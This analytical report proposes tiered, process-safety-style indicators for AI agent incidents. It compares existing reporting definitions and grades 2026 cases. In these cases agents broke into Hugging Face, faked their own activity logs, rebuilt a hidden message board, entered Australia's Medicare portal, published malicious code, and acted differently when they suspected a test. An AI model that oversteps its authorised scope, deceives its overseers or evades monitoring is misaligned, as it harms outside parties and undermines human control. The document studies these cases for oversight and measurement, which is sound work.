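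AFPM similarly makes the modest claim that its programme helps to reduce the risk of major accidents "when acted upon", by finding underlying causes and preventing repeats. Røed, Vinnem and Nistov argue in *Artikkel om årsakene til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel* that counting Norway's leaks is not enough without understanding why they occur. Investigating a single leak well can lead to a useful repair, even if there are too few leaks each year to show a trend.

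Insurers start from large losses and look at what came before them. A presentation by Zirngast on the insurer Swiss Re's experience lists warning signs with the accidents they preceded. These include unplanned shutdowns at Macondo, the well that Deepwater Horizon was drilling, and at Chevron's refinery in Pembroke, Wales. Texas City and Macondo both had outstanding safety recommendations, and managers at a plant on the Humber had postponed maintenance without a formal risk assessment. After the explosion at Pembroke in June 2011, the British prime minister spoke of the site's good safety record.

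Such a list is a sensible source of indicators but does not test them, because it leaves out plants that had the same warning signs and no disaster. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plants will have a major accident in the coming year. Eighteen of the 20 have had unplanned shutdowns, and so have 588 of the other 980. The risk is then 3 per cent at plants with shutdowns and 0.5 per cent at plants without. Shutdowns are a good way to rank plants by risk but a very poor way to forecast accidents, since 588 of the 606 plants with shutdowns will not have one. If shutdowns were just as common at plants that had no accident, they would not help with ranking either.

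### Why a useful warning can look useless

Indicators are also hard to test because managers are supposed to act on them. When a warning leads to a repair that prevents an explosion, the records show a warning and no accident, just as they would for a false alarm.

Suppose that 20 of 200 plants have deteriorated, so that their risk of a major accident is 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 1 per cent, and that an indicator identifies exactly those 20. The table shows how many accidents to expect in a year.

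| | Accidents at the 20 plants with a warning | Accidents at the other 180 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the warnings | 2.0 (10 per cent of plants) | 1.8 (1 per cent) |
| Managers fix the problems at once | 0.2 (1 per cent) | 1.8 (1 per cent) |

If managers fix the problems behind the warnings, plants with and without a warning have the same accident rate, and a researcher who compared them would conclude that a perfect indicator was worthless. If the repairs made the 20 plants with warnings safer than average, a warning would seem to predict fewer accidents.

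Accident investigators, by contrast, study cases in which nobody acted on the warnings, so they nearly always find warnings that came true. If someone had repaired the level gauge and the alarm at Texas City before the startup, the accident would probably not have happened, and nobody would have recorded the fault reports as a correct prediction.

The same argument can also be used to defend a bad indicator, because any company can say that its warnings prevented explosions. The claim is more believable if the company can show what fault it found after a warning, such as a relief valve that would not have opened, and what would have happened if the fault had not been fixed.

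Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing an outcome that managers have not yet had time to change. As soon as the results come in, they could send inspectors to plants with good and bad scores, without telling them the scores, and count the serious faults at each plant. If plants with bad scores had no more faults than the others, the company could no longer explain the absence of accidents by saying it had acted on the warnings.

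## How AI incidents are graded by severity today

Refineries that follow API 754 count the same kinds of event, but AI has no equivalent standard. Since 2024, governments, researchers and companies have written several definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether an event must harm someone to count.

The disagreement began to matter in 2026 because of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In July, agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other developers then disclosed similar events. Many were like a gas leak that blows away, in that an agent had gone where it should not have but had done little visible damage.

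### The OECD's five grades

OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm. It has three grades of actual harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two of potential harm (AI hazard and serious AI hazard). An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, which the research blog beSpacific quotes in full:

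- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster, according to techUK, a British trade association. The OECD spent over 18 months on the definitions and studied how other industries define incidents, according to its *Name it to tame it*.

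An AI hazard is defined much more loosely than a near miss at a refinery. The OECD runs a public monitor that uses AI to label news stories. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), classes a company's warning about its future models as an AI hazard, although no harm had occurred. An agent that almost caused a blackout would also be a hazard, so a count of hazards mixes predictions with near misses.

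The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* also provides a template with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can choose to adopt it, but it does not require companies to report anything.

### Serious incidents in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses a single grade, the serious incident, which excludes near misses. An incident qualifies if an AI system has led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

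Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines are a poor guide to severity, since providers have longer to report a death than a power failure. The European Commission planned for Article 73 to apply from August 2026. But in July the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the article will probably have little to apply to before then.

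Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model), which developers should report within five days.

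OpenAI said in September 2026 that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU code in full. Both have a point, because the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but much misaligned behaviour causes no serious harm.

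### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
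- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

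Three of the four triggers require harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the first trigger would not apply until someone was hurt, even though the developer could not get the weights back. A refinery with a similar rule would count a release only after it burned someone. The fourth trigger covers behaviour even when it causes no harm, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

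Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised, combined information every year from January 2027.

The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, was an early test of the law. A state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like the deception in the fourth trigger. But somebody would still have had to decide whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure that. API's threshold of 500 kg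 of gas in an hour is much easier to apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought New York's definitions largely into line with California's.

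### Counting behaviour without harm

In October 2026, three American federal agencies issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance's two new terms. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. An SI control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. An SI control near-miss is not an incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

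*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In Hoefer's example, a model from Anthropic, another AI developer, was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them. This would barely count as an incident under most harm-based definitions, but Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident.

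The definition excludes actions caused by an outsider who tricks the agent. This helps analysts tell apart an agent that departs from its instructions and one that somebody has hijacked, although the victim may suffer the same damage either way. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guidance for neglecting victims. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents at four developers between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. Mitiga sells security products to potential victims, but the gap is real because the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims was doing so when it was affected.

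OpenAI adopted a disclosure scheme in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, staff can flag a case of misalignment, and reviewers put it in one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones. The tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need rather than by severity. A serious case is quite likely to need a long investigation and so have no deadline. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

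### Severity in the public databases

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a research project, has the most detailed severity scale. It rates events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents submitted by experts and members of the public. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, and the project reports that they match an expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

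The tracker rates reported harm, and its Negligible rating includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A near-disaster and a trivial glitch could therefore both receive the lowest rating in every category. The scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Because people choose what to submit, the tracker's guidance is to treat trends as indicative only.

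The next table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | What triggers it | Grades | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Harm, or a plausible risk of harm | Five | None | The public, through the OECD's monitor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm | One | 2 to 15 days | National authorities |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | One | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
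| California SB 53 | Mostly harm, plus some deception by a model | One | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The state; the public sees combined information |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | One | 72 hours | The state |
| US federal guidance | Uninstructed behaviour, or a near miss | Two | None fixed | The federal agencies, if the company shares it |
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour | None; three tracks | 6 or 12 business days, or none | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish |
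| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A report in the AI Incident Database | Five for each of 13 harms | None | The public |

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It obtained non-public files and left a small test file on a government server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader network compromise, but called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

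The table applies each definition to these facts. The answers are judgements based on the published outcome, and a regulator with more information might decide differently.

| Definition | Does the event count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Doubtful | Nobody was injured and no service is known to have failed, though unauthorised access might count as harm to property |
| OECD AI hazard | Yes, if it is not an incident | Similar access could plausibly expose private records |
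| EU AI Act serious incident | No | The event caused none of the listed harms, and the agent was an internal one working on an Australian site |
| EU code of practice | Arguable | It depends on whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California critical safety incident | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and the remaining trigger requires deception of OpenAI and a higher catastrophic risk |
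| US federal control incident | Probably yes | The agent took significant actions that OpenAI did not intend, and the definition does not require harm |

The AI Incident Database's page *Government of Australia* lists the event as Incident 1707. On the MIT tracker's scale, the event would probably rate Negligible for most of the 13 harms.

The classifications would still differ if the outcome had been much worse, for example if the agent had copied the medical records of a million people. The OECD would very likely class that as an incident because it would violate their privacy. In California, it would probably still not be a critical safety incident unless it led to physical injury or to property losses of more than $1 billion. The federal agencies would call it a control incident whether it involved a million stolen records or one test file.

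The case also shows that a reporting deadline can do little if nobody notices the event. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, the team emailed the Australian agency whose server the agent had entered. If the deadlines had applied and started on 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day limit on 17 August and California's on 27 August, but none would have shortened the delay before 12 August. The reports would also have gone to regulators in New York, Brussels or California, not to the Australian agency.

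### Counts without rates

API calculates a rate by dividing events by hours worked. None of the legal duties in the comparison table requires a company to report how much its systems are used, so nobody could calculate a similar rate from the reports. On California's form, for example, a company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

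Santoro (2026) considers the lack of a denominator, a measure of how much AI is used, the field's most important unsolved measurement problem (*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*). If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much. He regards self-driving cars as the main exception, because American regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. For deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video, there is no agreed unit. It could be the number of files made, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which they could do harm.

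Exposure may be easier to measure for agents in testing. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it has at least a rough count of runs. If a developer found 10 control incidents in one billion runs one year and 20 in four billion the next, the rate per run would have halved even though the number of incidents had doubled. OpenAI warned against treating its published cases as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

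### Proposals to report near misses

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published the most direct proposal, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It recommends that governments make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers have fixed the problems. GovAI argues that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

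Process safety supports much of this. At Texas City, each earlier release from the blowdown system was a chance to discover that the drum was unsafe. Hoefer similarly argues that near misses in AI can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows only what failed once. Investigators can learn from such events even if, as at refineries, nobody has shown that the number of near misses predicts a disaster.

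A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended a narrower duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A state office could easily receive more near-miss reports than it can read, especially if nobody has agreed on what a near miss is. For example, the Mitiga executive's count rose from the roughly 30 accounts that developers had disclosed to more than 80 once the executive added other documented cases. Near-miss counts at Texas City also depended heavily on how a near miss was defined.

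Hoefer objects that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company. The report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and engineers elsewhere could use these details to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes addressing this problem by piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it can probably still be used against the company. A broader safe harbour could also protect a careless company, so its value depends on what it covers. It is easier to justify protecting the act of reporting than the conduct that led to the incident.

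Other researchers think the reporting duties apply to too few organisations. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, small enough to run on local machines, powered a worm that adapted as it spread between devices. They also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold. An accident at a small chemical plant can be as deadly as one at a large refinery, and API assigns the tier by what escaped, not by the size of the company.

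## What a tiered indicator for AI incidents would need

The scheme below is an illustration, not an adopted standard. For each main part of the industrial schemes, it gives a possible equivalent for AI agents, whose actions on computer systems leave records that an analyst can count.

### What would count as a release

API 754 starts from a loss of primary containment, which an inspector can confirm without knowing the cause. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a boundary event, in which the agent acts on a real system, account or person outside the scope its operator authorised. An agent that reads private files on a stranger's server has caused a boundary event, whether it was following a bad instruction, making a mistake or trying to cheat in a test.

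Leaving the cause of an event out of the indicator helps because explanations change. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined 18 incidents and rated their confidence in who acted separately from their confidence in why. For the Hugging Face break-in and four incidents at Anthropic, they were highly confident that an AI agent was responsible but only moderately confident about the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) put most of the blame on how the tests were set up. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models' reasoning was biased towards treating their targets as simulated. A count of boundary events would have been the same under either explanation.

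The definition works only if somebody has set a scope. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where its models could look for the information they had to find, so on a literal reading nothing was out of bounds. Similarly, the tower at Texas City had no upper limit for its liquid level. It would help to have a default rule that the scope covers only systems the operator owns or has permission to use, unless the operator has written something narrower.

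Somebody also has to record the event. API gives this job to the company that operates the unit, even if a contractor was doing the work. For AI agents, the job could fall to the organisation that started the run, which would also have to tell the model's developer and anyone affected.

### Grading by what could have happened

API's threshold quantity puts a large leak in Tier 1 even if the gas blows away harmlessly. A comparable measure for an AI agent is how much access it gained and to what kind of system. The thresholds in the next table are invented.

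| Kind of system | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website or business system | The agent reads non-public information or changes something | The agent gains control of the system |
| System with private records about people | The agent gets in but does not reach the records | The agent reaches the records |
| Software that many other systems install | The agent submits a harmless change without permission | The agent submits or publishes harmful code, whether or not anyone installs it |
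| Hospital, power, water or similar service | The agent tries to get in and fails | The agent gets in |

Any boundary event that injured someone or interrupted an essential service would also be in Tier 1. The next table applies these rules to five events from 2026.

| Event | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 1 | They gained administrator-level control of systems that many developers rely on |
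| An Anthropic model published a malicious software package | 1 | The package ran on 15 real systems |
| An agent in a British government test submitted malicious code to a public software project | 1 | The code was harmful, although a volunteer refused it |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 2 | It obtained non-public files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records |
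| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications | 2 | It changed something on a real government website |

The volunteer's refusal does not lower the tier, because the organisation running the test could not have counted on it. API applies the same principle to relief-valve discharges that reach an unsafe location.

These thresholds rest on much less evidence than API's. Chemists know how poisonous a gas is, and engineers can model how it spreads. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether controlling an ordinary website is as dangerous as viewing private records, so a committee would have to set the first values by judgement and revise them as cases accumulated.

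METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, already grades incidents in another way, by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on two four-tier scales, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and one for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

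METR's scale describes how hard an agent is to control more than how much damage it could do. An agent that carefully hides a shortcut in a spreadsheet would score higher for deception than one that openly deletes a company's records. Deception and potential damage are both worth grading, since a well-hidden event has more time to get worse. However, an analyst can usually establish an agent's access from a log, while judging deception takes more interpretation.

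### Severity points

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied severity weights to incidents involving self-driving vehicles. About 96 per cent of the incidents were negligible or minor, and only three were severe enough to carry a weight of 10, so the weights added little information. API's points have a similar weakness when applied to a single refinery.

The top of API's scale would also be too low for AI incidents. Suppose a scheme gave points for the number of outside systems affected, with bands that triple as API's do for quantity. The package that ran on 15 systems would score 9, but an event that reached 27 systems and one that reached 27 million would both score 27. Harmful software can copy itself or spread through updates, so an AI scale would need many more bands. Publishing the number of events in each band would be safer than adding up the points.

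### Runs, tasks or agent-hours

API divides events by hours worked. For agents, the main candidates are runs, tasks and agent-hours, and each can mislead.

| Denominator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (one attempt at a task by one agent) | Easy to count | A run can last minutes or more than a day |
| Tasks | Close to what users want done | One task can occupy hundreds of agents |
| Agent-hours | Allows for the length of runs and the number of agents | A faster model does more in an hour, so its rate can rise even if it is no more likely to misbehave on a given task |

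Counting incidents per run suits tests in which every agent gets the same challenge. Counting them per agent-hour is probably better for everyday work, where jobs vary much more in length.

Whatever the unit, the denominator should count only work in which the event could have happened. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a later search of about that many transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. The search found a fourth incident, which put the rate below one per 100 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell more than 2,500-fold, presumably because most of the added transcripts came from work with little chance of such an event.

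The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A company that searches less thoroughly will report fewer events, so every company should also publish how many records it searched and how.

### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published enough detail to compare several ways of counting incidents. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

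| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 16 |

AISI adds that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. If all 19 count as one incident, the rate is 0.8 per 100 runs. The rate is therefore 16, 8 or 0.8, depending on whether the analyst counts actions, runs or incidents.

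A count of actions, like a count of thin spots on a corroded tank, depends on how finely the analyst divides them up. If an agent sends five messages to one person, the analyst could record one action or five. Runs have clear beginnings and ends, so the share of runs with a boundary event is the better measure for comparing models. The number of incidents is more useful to the people affected, who want to know how many separate attacks there were.

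The overall share of runs with unsanctioned actions, 8 per cent, depends on the mix of models. At the rates in the table, 122 runs of Mythos 5 would have produced about 26 such runs, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced three or four. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined, but this does not prove them safe, because a true rate of nearly 7 per cent would produce the same result about one time in 20.

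The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had.

None of these rates describes ordinary use, although the tests still reveal something useful about the agents. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. By mistake, some of its prompts also implied that the agent had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. The agents were attempting a difficult hacking exercise, which most customers never ask for.

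Safeguards could change the result greatly. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents. OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction when it used the same software set-up as its products, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. These are companies' own findings from other tests, so dividing AISI's 8 per cent by 100 would not give a reliable rate for everyday use either. It would be better to publish separate series for tests without safeguards, tests with safeguards and everyday use. A high rate in the first series would show how much depends on the safeguards.

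### One break-in or 700 events?

The Hugging Face break-in raises the counting question on a larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July 2026. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model running under reduced safeguards was mainly responsible.

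OpenAI treats this as one incident, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside investigators' full account. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as a departure from a specified norm by one agent or one coordinated set of agents, which gives the same count. API would also count one event, as it would for Texas City.

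The attack by 700 agents is better counted as one event. If it counted as 700, and the next year brought 300 unrelated break-ins by single agents, the total would fall by more than half while the number of attacks rose from one to 300. But a count of one doesn't show the attack's scale, so the record should also include the number of agents, how long they were active and how many organisations they affected. The 700 agents were 58 per cent of the 1,200 on the message board, not of all OpenAI's agents.

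Anthropic's incidents are harder to count. Four of the six runs in its first count attacked the same company, and Anthropic sensibly treated them as one incident. But all four incidents it eventually found happened in tests built by one outside partner, and in each a set-up mistake had left internet access open. An analyst who grouped events by cause could count all four incidents as one.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that DORA, the European Union's rules on computer failures in finance, combines related incidents with the same root cause when applying its size thresholds. An AI scheme could use a similar compromise, counting Anthropic's incidents separately but adding up their effects when deciding whether the underlying fault was serious. This would also catch a series of small events, which API's tiers miss. Counting incidents by cause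 instead would be risky, because a company could reduce its total by claiming that several had the same cause.

### Safeguards called upon and safeguards checked

A Tier 3 event for AI would challenge a safeguard without leading to a boundary event. Examples include a network filter blocking an agent's attempt to reach an outside system, a monitor stopping a run, and a test revealing that a supposedly sealed environment is open to the internet.

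Some industries count threats to a safeguard even when the safeguard wasn't needed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of American nuclear plants, which must report events that could have disabled a backup cooling system, whether or not the system failed or was needed. An AI company could similarly record every hour that agents worked with their monitor switched off.

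The Hugging Face break-in had many early signs. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's chronology, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another from 12 May and reached the internet from 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. An internal team noticed problems in late May, but the response was inadequate. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased their message board, but four days later the agents had set it up again. A Tier 3 count might have brought these signs to a senior manager's attention, although Texas City shows that managers can fail to act on a warning.

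As at refineries, the share of demands on which a safeguard failed would be a better guide than the raw number of demands.

Tier 4 would track the routine work that keeps the safeguards in order. The 2026 incidents suggest several candidates.

| Possible Tier 4 indicator | Incident in which it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Share of sealed test environments that staff have checked for internet access before use | Anthropic's: neither the company nor its partner knew that access was open |
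| Share of agent-hours with live monitoring | Hugging Face: OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning during the tests |
| Share of test tasks that staff have confirmed an agent can complete within its scope | AISI's: some prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go further |
| Share of security warnings that staff resolve on time | Hugging Face: warnings from May did not lead to an adequate response |
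| Number of overdue risk reviews after a change of model | AISI's: it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough |

The monitoring indicator has some support from OpenAI's later work. The company reports that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Counting completed checks is not enough, because staff can sign for them falsely, as happened with the alarm checks at Texas City. Anthropic and its partner could both have signed a form stating that a test environment had no internet access, and both would have been wrong. A better check is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment. The British method would pair this leading indicator with a lagging one, such as the number of sealed environments in which an agent later found a way out.

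### Where the analogy is weakest

AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a refinery can run the same tower for decades. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to AISI's July incident, measuring how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to a target outside its task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. An annual count that combined these models would not show how any one of them behaves.

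The chance that an attempt succeeds also changes. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, rather than the harm the attack might do. A more capable model might get past the same obstacles. In the escalation formula for major accidents, the number of precursors and the chance that each one escalates would then both rise.

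The best reply is that researchers can rerun an AI incident, which nobody can do with an explosion. Anthropic recreated the circumstances of its own incidents and found that newer models acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. If every new model had to take the same tests before release, a company could estimate the model's behaviour afresh without waiting years for events. Indicators of network isolation and monitoring would also remain comparable when the model changed. But repeated tests answer only part of the objection, because they cannot show how often an attempt would grow into a disaster in the real world.

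**Copies of a model can fail together.** Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a boundary event in any month. If the agents are independent, the company will have about ten events in a typical month. Now suppose that all 1,000 share a flaw, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it in all of them at once. The average is still ten events a month, but the company has an 89 per cent chance of going a whole year without any. A year without events would be very weak evidence of safety in the second case, and the usual small-count statistics would make the company look much safer than it is because they assume independent events.

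One advantage of shared flaws is that a developer can learn about all the copies from a failure in one. A correction to a model can also reach every copy, whereas tightening a flange at one refinery does nothing for the flanges elsewhere. A scheme should therefore require a developer to test whether a boundary event can recur in other copies, and to report how many copies were in use at the time. These requirements would not prevent the first failure from happening in hundreds of places at once.

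Unlike a flange, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The AISI researchers read the reasoning that models wrote out as they worked. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its behaviour was being tested. Later Anthropic models, which attacked far less often, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better training. GPT-6 Astra presented the opposite difficulty. It stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fake, and it might have been more careful if it had treated the targets as real.

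People behave differently under observation too, and plants have long had to allow for staff who follow procedures only during an audit. The remedy is to rely more on records of normal work and less on tests, and to take those records from network logs rather than from a model's own account. METR found that no agent in its 44 cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence might never have reached METR's list, and METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

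Deliberate misuse is unlike an equipment failure such as a leaking flange. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital chooses the time and target and can try again after a failure. The number of attempts depends on what criminals want, so it could double without any change in the model. Past events are also a poor guide to future ones when attackers can look for weaknesses that the last repair didn't fix.

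Misuse, which Lemieux and Abouzeid left out of their study, therefore needs a separate count. The two counts could share severity grades, since the loss of a hospital's records does no less harm if someone planned it. As a leading indicator, a company could hire specialists to attack its safeguards and publish the share of attempts that succeeded, much as Norway's regulator divides failures of safety equipment by the number of tests. This would partly measure how strong the safeguards are, but not how many criminals will try to get past them.

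### What carries over most easily

Three practices from process safety are useful almost regardless of whether AI agents resemble refineries. One is to count routine errors separately from precursors of severe harm. If an AI company combined wrong answers and boundary events in one total, a fall in wrong answers could hide a doubling of boundary events and reassure managers, as falling injury rates did at BP. Separate counts prevent this mistake even if nobody knows how closely errors and boundary events are related.

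Companies should also publish their exposure, such as the number of runs or agent-hours in a year. Lemieux and Abouzeid found a denominator only in AISI's report, although Anthropic's July post gives the number of runs it reviewed. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for access that would show how often similar incidents occurred during training. The companies already have much of this information, and a yearly total would reveal little about their products. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that studying trends across incidents also requires a common classification and reporting system. Without one, two companies could both publish their exposure but count different events as incidents.

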